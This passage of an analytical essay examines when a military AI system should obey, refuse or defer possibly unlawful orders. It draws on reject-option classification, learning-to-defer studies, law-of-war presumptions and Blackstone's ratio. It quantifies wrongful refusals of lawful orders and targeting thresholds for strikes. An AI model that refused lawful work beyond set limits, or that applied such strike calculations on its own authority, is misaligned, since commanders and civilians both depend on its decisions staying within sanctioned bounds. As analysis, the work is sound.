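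Let R be 1 and K be 10, and let each deferral carry a loss of 0.3 in delay and staff time. The expected loss from obeying is 10p, which exceeds 0.3 once p passes 3 per cent. The expected loss from refusing is 1 − p, which exceeds 0.3 as long as p is below 70 per cent. The system should therefore obey below 3 per cent, refuse above 70 per cent and defer in between. The deferral band narrows as the loss from deferring rises, and it closes when that loss reaches 10/11, or about 0.91. Beyond that point, the system should decide for itself at the old threshold of 9 per cent.

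In the example with a d' of 2, the system would refuse only about two orders outright. It would defer about 125, of which 14 are unlawful, and obey the other 873, including four unlawful ones. If the reviewer is always right, the total penalty, including the reviewer's time, falls from 119 to 81.

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that the rule is unsuitable when a machine has only estimated them from data, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that separate thresholds for each class work better in that case. But the system only has to know which side of each boundary a case falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. It can refuse an order without knowing whether the order is 80 or 95 per cent likely to be unlawful. The lower boundary is harder to apply, because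 telling a 2 per cent risk from a 4 per cent risk takes a great many past cases.

The outcome also depends on the reviewer, and studies of deferral have often assumed a perfect one. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) describes a system that passes hard questions from a language model to a human expert. The system can be more accurate than the model alone in about 30 per cent less time, but the paper acknowledges that it treats the expert as all-knowing. In a military setting, human review can go wrong in four ways.

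There may be no time to wait for an answer. In the example, all 111 lawful orders that the system deferred would then lapse, three times as many as it would have refused if it had decided alone.

Reviewers may also get too many cases. At the rate of the American strikes on Iran, a system that deferred one order in eight would send them about 43 a day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out what a language model should do when its experts have a queue. Each new deferral delays those behind it, so the best threshold depends on the length of the queue, and once the queue is full the model must decide without help. A commander would want to know that the same doubtful order might go to a lawyer on a quiet morning but be carried out without review during an offensive.

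Tired reviewers become less accurate as well as slower. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note large, systematic shifts in human performance in radiology, aviation and the courts. Their system adjusts which cases it hands to the expert based on the expert's recent performance. That works when someone soon finds out whether the expert was right, which is much harder when the question is whether a strike is legal.

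The worst reviewer is the officer who gave the order. If this officer confirms every order the system sends back, all 14 of the deferred unlawful orders go ahead. The system then stops only the two it refused outright, compared with 12 if it had decided alone. The total loss rises to about 221, more than the 200 for a system that never refuses. Officers who gave an order in haste may well reconsider when the system questions it. But when a commander intends an unlawful order, deferral protects people only if someone else reviews it.

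Deferral also affects what the system can learn. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the machine gets feedback on whether it was right only in the cases it defers. If it becomes too confident about some type of case early on, it stops deferring that type and gets no feedback that could correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the machine assume the worst about its reliability until it has enough reviewed cases. This means more deferrals at the start, when a new system's users are likely to be least patient with it.

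### Disputed labels and disputed costs

All these sums assume that each order is either lawful or unlawful and that somebody can tell which. But experts often can't agree on whether an attack is proportionate. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) put two wartime scenarios to 289 academics from 11 countries specialising in the law or ethics of war, and to 234 American and Israeli officers. Both groups understood the principle of proportionality and responded to the relevant facts, but neither came close to agreeing on how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said of the coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of deaths that "nobody can actually say what this number should be" (Israel Democracy Institute, *Study Reveals*).

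Even modest disagreement over the labels can make a test unreliable when unlawful orders are rare. If the lawyers who label the 1,000 orders are wrong about one in 20 lawful orders and one in 20 unlawful ones, they will mark 49 lawful orders as unlawful, along with 19 of the 20 that are actually unlawful. A system that made no errors would then appear to have missed 49 of 68 unlawful orders. Swets and colleagues add that the labels must not depend on the system under test, so the lawyers should not see its output before they label the orders.

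One way around the difficulty is to redefine p as the probability that a large majority of qualified lawyers would call the order unlawful. The system would then refuse an order to shoot prisoners, which nearly all of them would call unlawful, but allow or defer a strike on which they disagree. This gives up on enforcing part of the law, since a strike that half of all lawyers consider disproportionate may be a crime. *In Bello Proportionality* draws a more radical conclusion from the same study, arguing that experts may be unable to give practical guidance on such cases at all. It proposes treating proportionality as a matter of the commander's character, which would leave a machine with nothing to estimate.

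A related objection is that the harms from the two errors can't be measured on one scale. A wrongful refusal might lose a battle and a wrongful compliance might kill a family, and many people would be unwilling to say how many wrongful refusals equal one wrongful compliance. Designers can avoid naming a ratio by capping the rate of one error and minimising the other. Swets and colleagues mention this approach, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) does something similar for deferral by limiting how often the machine may hand cases over.

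But a cap implies a ratio, even if nobody has thought about it. Suppose a commander insists that the system with a d' of 2 refuse no more than one lawful order in 100. It will refuse about 10 lawful orders and catch seven of the 20 unlawful ones. That is the best setting only if wrongful compliance is about three and a half times as bad as wrongful refusal, and a commander who disagrees with that figure should not set that cap. The calculation can't supply the right ratio, but people can use it to find the ratio their cap implies. The ratio can also differ between orders, just as the cost of approving a fraudulent payment in Elkan's example depends on the size of the payment.

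### Unknown base rates

The figure of 20 unlawful orders in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. If only two in 1,000 were unlawful and the cut-off stayed the same, the system would still refuse 36 lawful orders but catch only one unlawful one. Under the threshold rule, the system would then need much stronger evidence to refuse an order. With that stricter cut-off, it would refuse about two orders in all and usually miss both unlawful ones.

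Testing makes the problem worse because a convenient test set contains as many unlawful orders as lawful ones. Elkan gives a formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another. Here it divides the odds from a balanced test by 49, so an order that the system rates 83 per cent likely to be unlawful has a real probability of about 9 per cent. Engineers who applied the 9 per cent threshold to the unconverted probabilities would build a system that refused 549 of the 980 lawful orders.

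The correction assumes that lawful and unlawful orders each look the same in service as in the test, and that only their proportions have changed. That assumption will fail when commanders learn which words trigger a refusal and avoid them. The share of unlawful orders may also rise suddenly if a government turns to unlawful methods. The system should then refuse more readily, but it would still be set for a time when nearly every order was lawful, and the military would be unlikely to report the change.

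### Many copies of one model

A thousand officers who each judge one order will make different mistakes, but a thousand copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their errors come in clusters even if the expected number is the same. A system that misses eight unlawful orders in 1,000 on average might miss none for a year and then let through every strike in a campaign that its training had not prepared it for. Clustering also threatens the "always" side of the dilemma, because a whole force could stop at once if the model misreads one new type of lawful order.

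Copies of one system also make poor second opinions. Pooling the evidence of three systems that each have a d' of 2 and make independent errors would give a d' of about 3.5, but pooling three identical copies that see the same evidence would leave it at 2. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model forecasting events together were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the group did slightly worse than a single copy.

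Buying from several companies helps less than one might expect, because their models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to share errors, so a military that replaces each system with a better one may have fewer mistakes overall but find the remaining ones harder to catch with a second system.

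Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that such findings depend on which models and questions researchers choose and on how much agreement they would expect from independent models. A military can ask a narrower question, which is how many of the unlawful orders missed by its first system are stopped by the second. It could find out by giving both systems the same orders, provided these included enough clearly unlawful ones that the first system had missed.

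## What the law of war says to do when in doubt

The threshold at which an AI should refuse an order depends on how bad it is to wrongly obey compared with wrongly refusing. Designers can't calculate that, so they might look to the law of war, but its rules for doubtful cases favor opposite choices. An attacker who is unsure whether a target is civilian must treat it as civilian, while a soldier should normally obey an order even when unsure whether it is lawful.

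### The presumption of civilian status

The rule about targets comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers places that normally serve civilians, such as homes, schools and places of worship. If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using such a place for military action, they must presume it is not.

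Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Software could do some of this verification in seconds, for example by checking a location against a list of protected sites. Grimal and Pollard expect that commanders will eventually have a duty to use AI for this and to respect its refusals.

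The article does not specify who has to cancel an attack. The British government stated that the duty falls only on those with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so, according to *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998). An abort function makes it practically possible to cancel an attack, but on this reading a military could still give only its officers the authority to do so. Britain also declared that the Protocol's new rules apply only to conventional weapons. In its view, therefore, the presumption of civilian status does not govern nuclear strikes, although other rules of law still do.

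Britain also read "doubt" narrowly. It said article 50(1) applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar statement about troops and the military situation when it joined the Protocol in 2001, but did not use the word "substantial".

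Other states differ further. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan survey their positions in *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), published on Articles of War, West Point's blog about the law of war. One state's manual protects a person until the state's forces "are sure" that the person is not a civilian. Under another, commanders are to weigh any remaining doubt against "the consequences of not attacking", wording close to the threshold formula.

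### The American change of 2023

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it must still follow customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. In the 2015 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the department's lawyers wrote that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. They feared that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, as *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) recounts, and they also thought it could encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians. The December 2016 edition kept this position but ruled out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", a passage Nasu and Watts quote in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, published in Articles of War.

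In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position in its Law of War Manual, which now says commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. A man's age and sex alone are not enough to indicate that he is a target. Commanders may still attack "even if they have some doubt" if they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to protect civilians. The manual sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on how much time they have, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the value of the attack.

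The 2016 and 2023 texts therefore differ more in what a commander must initially presume than in how certain the commander must be before attacking. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes*, calls the new interpretation significant but says it creates confusion about implementation. In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, published in Articles of War, a military lawyer objects more sharply that legal advisers must now tell a commander to presume that a target is civilian in case of doubt, but cannot say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Every military practitioner the lawyer had spoken to disliked the change.

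Practice has since moved the other way. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the American military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm, though a partial restoration was possible. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a wider movement among military lawyers preparing for large-scale war, who want to interpret the law in ways that place fewer limits on commanders. An engineer who based the refusal threshold on current practice might set it at a very different level than one who based it on the manual.

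### Whether "doubt" gives a number

Article 50(1), read literally, applies to any doubt at all. But the military lawyer who objected to the American change points out that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations". A system built on the literal reading would therefore hardly ever let anyone fire. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, add that states have always attacked some targets despite doubt. They found no precise level of permitted doubt in either the Protocol or the Red Cross commentary on it.

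Courts and experts have mostly settled on reasonableness as the test for attacking when in doubt about a target. In the Galić case of 2003, a trial chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that soldiers must not attack a person when it is "not reasonable to believe" that the person is a combatant. Schmitt's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023) argues that what is reasonable depends on the target, and that attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable.

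Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects that balancing of this kind permits too much. If a commander values killing a rebel leader four times as highly as sparing one civilian, the threshold formula gives 4/5, so the commander could attack a man who was 79 per cent likely to be a bystander. Haque would forbid this, because a soldier must at least reasonably believe that the target is a combatant. Above that minimum, he requires more certainty the worse it would be to attack a civilian by mistake than to spare a combatant by mistake, and he also takes account of a moral difference between killing and letting die. For a targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, he almost always requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant.

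Schmitt could reply that his approach has a minimum too, because he says attackers must affirmatively conclude that the target is military. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a minimum but restates it as a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. It rejects Haque's further adjustment for the difference between killing and letting die as double-counting.

The table shows these readings as thresholds. The percentages are illustrative, since no state or court has adopted one. The cost ratio is how many times worse it is to kill a civilian than to spare a fighter.

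| Reading | Hold fire if the chance that the target is civilian exceeds | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any doubt (article 50(1), read literally) | about 1% | 99 |
| "Near certainty" (American counterterrorism strikes) | about 5% | 19 |
| Substantial doubt (United Kingdom) | about 25% | 3 |
| Reasonable commander (Galić, the 2023 manual) | varies, with no stated maximum | varies |
| Haque | 50% at most, falling towards 1% | 1 to 99 |

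These thresholds apply to the chance that the target is civilian, not the chance that the order is unlawful. A commander who reasonably mistakes a farmer for a fighter and orders him killed has not broken the rule. By the definitions used so far, a machine that carried out the order would not have wrongly complied, even though it killed a civilian. Designers who want to prevent such deaths as well as crimes need a lower threshold than the law requires.

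Schmitt also points out that a target should be given less value when it is less certain what the attack will achieve. Suppose a system has a threshold of 25 per cent, and a strike has an 80 per cent chance of killing a bomb-maker, whose death has a 50 per cent chance of disrupting the enemy's network. The expected benefit is 40 per cent of what it would be if both were certain, so the cost ratio rises from 3 to 7.5 and the threshold drops to about 12 per cent. Schmitt would also discount the value for doubt about who the man is, but the threshold formula already accounts for that doubt, so an engineer who added this discount would count it twice.

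A system that followed the 2023 manual would need a rule about which kinds of evidence can overcome the presumption of civilian status, as well as a threshold. If 95 per cent of military-age men in a district were fighters, a program given only a man's age, sex and district would put the chance that he was a civilian at 5 per cent. With a threshold of 25 per cent, it would clear the attack. The manual's example about military-aged men suggests that treating him as a fighter would still be speculation, because nothing he had done indicated that he was one.

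Lawyers also disagree about whether the presumption covers what people do as well as who they are. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. A man digging beside a road, for example, might be burying a bomb or mending a drain. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan report Schmitt's suggestion that, when civilians create such doubt by choice, attackers could presume that they are taking part. That would reverse the presumption in some of the cases a drone's software is most likely to encounter.

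### Why a machine needs an explicit figure

People can work with a vague standard because a commander applies it to one case at a time, and a court can later ask whether the decision was reasonable. Schmitt says well-trained professionals do much of the analysis intuitively. Schmitt and Schauss express their approach in formulas but warn against using them mechanically, and they leave the reasonable commander to decide when there is enough certainty.

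Software that gives each target a score needs a cut-off. Its designers can vary the cut-off with the value of the target or the danger to troops, but then they have to write down how much it varies. A language model may have no cut-off that anyone chose, but its training and instructions still make it refuse some doubtful orders and obey others, and testers can estimate a cut-off from those responses. If nobody in the military sets the cut-off, the supplier's engineers will, perhaps without noticing.

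An explicit figure creates political problems. If a force attacks 1,000 people whose average chance of being civilian is 4 per cent, it should expect to kill about 40 civilians by mistaking them for fighters, in addition to any bystanders. Few governments would want to publish that number, even though a force that relies on human judgment may kill just as many. A published threshold would also help enemy fighters look just civilian enough to escape attack. These are reasons to limit who sees the figure, but the people who approve the system still need to know it.

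### The presumption that orders are lawful

The rule about orders, by contrast, favours obedience. Under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys does so at their own peril. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, allows a defence of superior orders only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

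In the best-known American case, Lieutenant William Calley said in his defence that he had been following orders to clear the village of My Lai. The Court of Military Review held that obedience is no excuse if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would know the order was unlawful, or if the accused actually knew it was. On appeal, the majority of the highest military court kept that test. Chief Judge Darden dissented and would have excused a soldier unless the illegality was plain even to someone of the "commonest understanding".

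If "manifestly unlawful" meant at least 95 per cent likely to be unlawful, the threshold formula would imply that a wrongful refusal is 19 times as bad as a wrongful compliance. Few people would argue that it does 19 times as much harm. The "manifestly unlawful" rule also has other purposes, but only some of them apply to machines.

One purpose of excusing some soldiers who obey unlawful orders is fairness, since soldiers may face prison for refusing a lawful order or for carrying out a criminal one. An AI system doesn't face prison, so it doesn't need the excuse. The excuse also doesn't make the order lawful, so an AI system that carries out an unlawful order has wrongly complied even if a human in its place would have escaped conviction.

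Soldiers also tend to know less than their commanders. A former Army lawyer writing in the Deccan Herald argues that individual service members lack the information to judge most orders, and that an army cannot fight if each of them acts as an independent legal check. Lack of information is a weaker reason for obedience when an AI system has access to drone footage, intelligence reports and lists of protected sites, since it may have more information than the pilot and sometimes more than the commander. The Calley test is already stricter for people who know more, because anyone who actually knows an order is unlawful loses the defense of obedience. But the concern about discipline still applies, and a thousand copies of one model refusing together would be a greater threat to a force than one lieutenant refusing alone.

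Walker-Munro writes in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that Australian military personnel may presume an order is lawful if it shows no clear illegality and comes from a superior acting within their professional competence. They must seek clarification of an ambiguous order, and if none comes, they must act within the law of armed conflict. A machine under these rules would have a duty to defer in some cases. Germany goes further than the United States by requiring orders to serve an official purpose and respect human dignity.

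### One strike order under both presumptions

The former Army lawyer, who approved air strikes in Iraq, describes a kind of order that was common there. Ground troops report that they have cornered insurgents in a small farmhouse, and their commander calls in an F-16 to destroy it. The pilot, who has never seen the insurgents, asks whether civilians are present. The pilot is told that a military lawyer is in the operations centre and that the attack is cleared. The former Army lawyer thinks the pilot should drop the bomb, but that a platoon leader whose superior orders a prisoner killed should refuse.

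Suppose an AI system on the aircraft judges from its own sensors that there is a 30 per cent chance the house has no military use. A farmhouse is a dwelling, so the presumption in article 52(3) applies. With a threshold of 25 per cent, the system would refuse the order. But the order is not manifestly unlawful, so a system that followed the presumption about orders would release the bomb.

Human forces avoid this contradiction by dividing the work. The commander and the lawyer apply the presumption about targets when they decide on the attack, and the pilot presumes that they applied it properly. A pilot who sees children in the yard has information that the commander lacked and should hold fire.

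A machine could copy this arrangement by treating the commander's clearance as evidence. If commanders clear genuine targets nine times as often as mistaken ones, a clearance cuts the odds that the house is purely civilian from 3 to 7 to 1 to 21, or from 30 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. That is below the 25 per cent threshold, so the system may attack. The presumption that orders are lawful becomes an estimate of commanders' reliability, which a military could check against its own record. It would have to lower the estimate if its commanders became careless or began to give unlawful orders.

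The calculation works only if the commander knows something that the system does not, such as what the ground troops saw. If the commander relied on the same sensors, the clearance adds almost no information and the chance stays near 30 per cent. The worst arrangement would be for one model to recommend the target and then, when the order came back, to treat the commander's approval as confirmation. The commander would have approved the target because the model recommended it, so the approval would add no new evidence about the farmhouse.

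The pilot asked about civilians and learned only that a lawyer was present. A system that accepted such an answer would be checking authority again. For deferral to be useful, the system should instead ask for facts that would change its estimate, such as who saw the insurgents enter, how long ago, and whether anyone else lives there.

### Proportionality has no presumption

Suppose everyone is now certain that three insurgents and a family of four are in the farmhouse. The presumption of civilian status no longer applies, because it covers only cases of doubt. The house is a military target, the family are civilians, and the remaining question is whether the attack would be proportionate.

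Articles 50 and 52 do not cover attacks of doubtful proportionality, and no other rule in the Protocol presumes such attacks to be either proportionate or disproportionate. A designer who extended the presumption of civilian status to proportionality would be making a new rule, and the system might then refuse any strike on which reasonable lawyers disagreed.

A system could apply a numerical threshold to the target's status but refuse an order as disproportionate only in extreme cases, such as an order to destroy an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry. It would refer closer cases to a commander, along with its estimate of civilian deaths. The presumption about orders would then matter more for proportionality than for status, because the commander would decide most cases that were not clear-cut.

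### Whether a machine can afford more restraint

Soldiers sometimes fire in doubtful cases because waiting could get them killed, and the British and French statements and the 2023 manual all take the safety of troops into account. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots do not need to protect themselves when they are unsure of a target, so they can hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. On this view, an uncrewed system should refuse to fire at a lower level of doubt than a human in the same position.

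Haque's account of precautions supports the same conclusion. Under it, soldiers must take further precautions unless these would increase the risk to themselves substantially more than they would reduce the risk to civilians. Flying a drone lower to get a better view of a house puts its operators in no more danger. It makes losing the drone more likely, but Haque's test weighs risks to soldiers, not to equipment. A drone can also often circle and wait, and the information it gathers in that time may reduce wrongful refusals as well as wrongful attacks.

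The reply is that the British statement refers to the safety of a commander's troops, whom a drone often flies to protect, and that the drone's own safety was never the main concern. If insurgents in the farmhouse are firing on a platoon, every extra pass puts the soldiers outside at risk. An enemy who escapes because the drone held fire may also attack them the next day. But a commander can rarely estimate that danger well, and if it always justified firing when in doubt, the presumption would have little effect.

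Replacing a pilot with a machine removes the risk to the pilot, but how far this should lower the threshold for restraint depends on who else is in danger while the machine waits. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger when no friendly forces are nearby, as in many targeted killings, than when a drone is supporting troops under fire.

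## Blackstone's ratio and the weighting of wrongful action over inaction

The law of war does not specify how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one wrongful compliance. In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone gave a famous answer to a similar question in criminal law: "Better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer."

Other authorities chose different numbers, and Volokh (1997) collected dozens of them in *n Guilty Men*. In 1471, Chief Justice John Fortescue would have let twenty guilty people escape execution rather than execute one innocent person. Matthew Hale said five in the seventeenth century, and Benjamin Franklin said a hundred. Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century legal theorist, said a thousand, because he thought a court that executed people without being certain of their guilt would accept weaker and weaker evidence until it convicted at the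 judge's whim.

Jeremy Bentham suspected that writers kept raising the number of guilty people who should go free to spare one innocent person because it won them applause. He warned that this would end in a demand for absolute certainty, under which no court could punish anybody. A military AI that required absolute certainty before obeying an order would likewise refuse every order.

### A ratio of costs or a ratio of outcomes

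People read the maxim in two ways. Some take it to mean that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals. By the threshold formula, a court should then convict only if the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Pi, Parisi and Luppi, in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, read judges' ratios this way and want courts to tell jurors the percentage. For military orders, the same ratio gave the refusal threshold of about 9 per cent.

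| Source of the ratio | Guilty per innocent | Convict if the chance of guilt exceeds | Refuse if the chance of unlawfulness exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| American military courts since 1957 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Hale | 5 | 83% | 17% |
| Blackstone | 10 | 91% | 9% |
| Fortescue | 20 | 95% | 5% |
| Franklin | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| Maimonides | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Strictly, each maxim sets only a minimum, since someone who would free ten guilty people to save one innocent person might also free fifteen. The military courts cite a ratio of one but still require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they can't mean it as an exact trade-off.

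Others take the maxim as a ratio of outcomes, meaning that courts should produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) shows that a 91 per cent threshold would not have this result, though many assume it would.

Suppose two courts each try 200 people and convict only those who are more than 91 per cent likely to be guilty. In each court, 100 defendants are each 95 per cent likely to be guilty, so the court convicts them all, including five who are innocent. In the first court, the other 100 are each 80 per cent likely to be guilty. It acquits them all and frees 80 guilty people, or 16 for every innocent person it convicts. In the second court, the other 100 are each only 10 per cent likely to be guilty, so it frees ten guilty people, or two for every innocent person it convicts.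 The courts weigh the errors identically, but fewer of the second court's defendants are guilty. To free ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, the second court would have to acquit about 28 of the people who are each 95 per cent likely to be guilty.

The same thing happens with military orders. The system described earlier, with a d' of 2 and a cost ratio of 10, wrongly refused 36 lawful orders and obeyed eight unlawful ones, a ratio of 4.5 to one. If only two orders in 1,000 were unlawful, its best cut-off would produce about one wrongful refusal for each wrongful compliance. An inspector who expected ten to one would consider the system too obedient in both cases and demand more refusals, even though it was following the cost ratio exactly.

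Outcome ratios are also very hard to measure. Kanaya and Taylor (2025), in *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, studied people tried for minor offences in Virginia who already had convictions. They assumed that the defendants with the heaviest criminal fines in later years were guilty of the original charge, and measured how often courts had acquitted them. They estimate that courts acquitted between 18 and 42 per cent of guilty defendants who went to trial, depending on the offence and the defendant's race and gender. They also estimate that courts convicted 40 to 70 per cent of innocent defendants who went to trial, but warn against relying on that figure.

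### Whether ten is too high

The philosopher Larry Laudan accepts reading Blackstone's ratio as a comparison of the harm done by wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, but he wants a much lower ratio for repeat offenders. *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Laudan 2018) assumes that a violent repeat offender whom a court wrongly acquits will commit at least 1.2 serious crimes in the three years he would have spent in prison. Laudan counts 2.2 people harmed by a wrongful conviction: the innocent prisoner and the 1.2 victims of the real culprit, who is still free. The ratio is therefore 2.2 to 1.2, which puts the threshold for conviction at 65 per cent. First-time offenders reoffend about a third as often, so their threshold is 85 per cent, which Laudan considers close enough to the present standard to leave alone.

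Walen (2017) reviews Laudan's book *The Law's Flaws* and sets out the estimates behind this proposal. Laudan puts the harm from wrongful acquittals at 4.7 times the harm from wrongful convictions. He estimates that raising the standard of proof enough to spare 1,000 more innocent people from conviction would also free about 40,000 guilty people, who would go on to harm 48,000 people.

Laudan's figure of 2.2 is doubtful because it measures the two errors from different baselines. Acquitting an innocent man doesn't catch the real culprit unless the police start looking again. If they don't, the culprit's 1.2 crimes happen whether the court convicts or acquits, so they don't affect the comparison. The ratio of harm from a wrongful conviction to harm from a wrongful acquittal then falls to 1 to 1.2, and the threshold for conviction falls to 45 per cent, so courts would convict some people who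 were more likely innocent than guilty. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that counting victims leaves out something important about convicting the innocent.

Walen says criminal law exists mainly to hold guilty people to account, so a court may not declare someone guilty merely because locking them up would be useful. Walen also mentions the view that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but considers the difference slight.

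Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, disputes the numbers because nobody knows the true error rates and the harms are not equal. Only about 6 per cent of the violent crimes in Laudan's data were murders or rapes, and Findley thinks most people would rather be the victim of any but the most serious crimes than go to prison for something they hadn't done. A wrongful conviction is also certain to harm someone, whereas the 1.2 later crimes are an average, and a particular defendant may commit none. Findley would put the effort into better investigations and trials, which can reduce both errors. In signal detection terms, this means raising d' instead of arguing about the threshold.

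*Tradeoffs Between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* calls Laudan's proposal unconstitutional and suggests long periods of supervised release for violent offenders instead. A court could then treat a new crime as a breach of parole. The military equivalent would be to keep watching a doubtful target instead of choosing between killing him and losing him.

### Effects beyond the single case

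Daniel Epps makes a different objection in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015). Even if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court system that follows the ratio may not be better, even for the innocent. When courts convict fewer offenders, legislators may lengthen sentences to maintain deterrence, and innocent people who are still convicted serve the longer terms. If crime rises, there will be more trials, and courts could convict more innocent people in total even if they do so in a smaller share of cases. Innocent prisoners may also face more stigma if the public believes that courts rarely convict innocent people.

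Joel Johnson replied in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* that many of the pressures Epps describes would exist whatever the standard of proof, and that Blackstone's principle promotes equality. John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur cited happiness research suggesting that conviction itself harms a person's well-being far more than a longer sentence does. In *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, Epps conceded that these critics had good reasons to call his analysis incomplete and one-sided, but he still held that people who design a system can't simply adopt the weights that feel right in a single case.

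That point applies to military AI. Suppose a system stops 12 of 20 unlawful orders but also refuses 36 lawful ones. If commanders grow tired of it and send half of their strikes, lawful and unlawful alike, through units that don't have it, it will stop only six unlawful orders. Epps's point about stigma also has a parallel. If the public believes that the system almost never lets an unlawful strike through, the families of people killed in such a strike may find it harder to get an investigation.

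### From the courtroom to the strike

The 9 per cent threshold assumes that a wrongful strike compares with a missed target roughly as a wrongful conviction compares with a wrongful acquittal. Whether that holds depends first on what the missed target would have done. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen wrote of Blackstone's maxim that "everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing". Laudan's repeat offender commits his 1.2 crimes over three years, but a fighter who escapes a strike may kill several people within a minute.

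Suppose a man near a convoy is carrying either a rocket launcher or a camera tripod. If he is a fighter, he will kill five soldiers, and if he is a bystander, the strike will kill only him. If only the number of deaths matters, a wrongful strike is one-fifth as bad as a wrongful failure to strike, so the system should fire even if he is 80 per cent likely to be a bystander. Haque's minimum of reasonable belief would rule this out. But most targets are not about to attack anyone. If sparing a bomb-maker today would lead to an average of 0.1 deaths before the next chance to stop him, a wrongful strike is exactly ten times as bad as a wrongful failure to strike, so Blackstone's ratio may suit some strikes, but only by coincidence.

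Courts have months to decide, and a defence lawyer challenges the evidence. An estimate of 95 per cent that survives a trial is more reliable than the same estimate based on a video feed and one informant. The lack of a trial doesn't change the relative weight of wrongful action and inaction, but it makes the system's probabilities less reliable, and they will probably err towards attack if everyone who supplies the evidence is looking for targets. Where there is time to gather more evidence, a force can demand more certainty. *Detention as Targeting* (Waxman, 2008) proposes this for suspected terrorists in military detention, with the required certainty rising the longer the military holds them.

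The person in the house has no lawyer and, in practice, no judge. Vladeck (2014), in *Targeted Killing and Judicial Review*, quotes Jeh Johnson, formerly the Pentagon's chief lawyer, as saying that the courts are "simply not equipped" to take part in targeting decisions. Volokh describes a 1979 case in which the Supreme Court declined to extend the strong presumption against wrongful conviction to people whom the state wanted to commit to mental hospitals, partly because it reasoned that family and friends would look out for anyone committed by mistake. Family and friends cannot help a man after a missile has killed him, so by this reasoning mistaken strikes deserve at least as much weight as mistaken convictions.

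Epps argues that Blackstone's maxim became prominent largely because many crimes then carried only one penalty, death, and that this no longer justifies it. But an air strike still kills people, and they have no chance to appeal, so Blackstone's original reason for caution fits a strike better than it fits a modern trial for theft.

But a wrongful conviction also brands an innocent person a criminal, which a strike doesn't do, since a lawful target may be a conscript who has done nothing wrong. Walen insists that punishing someone and stopping an imminent threat need separate justifications. If part of the weight given to wrongful convictions comes from the injustice of condemning an innocent person, that part doesn't carry over to strikes.

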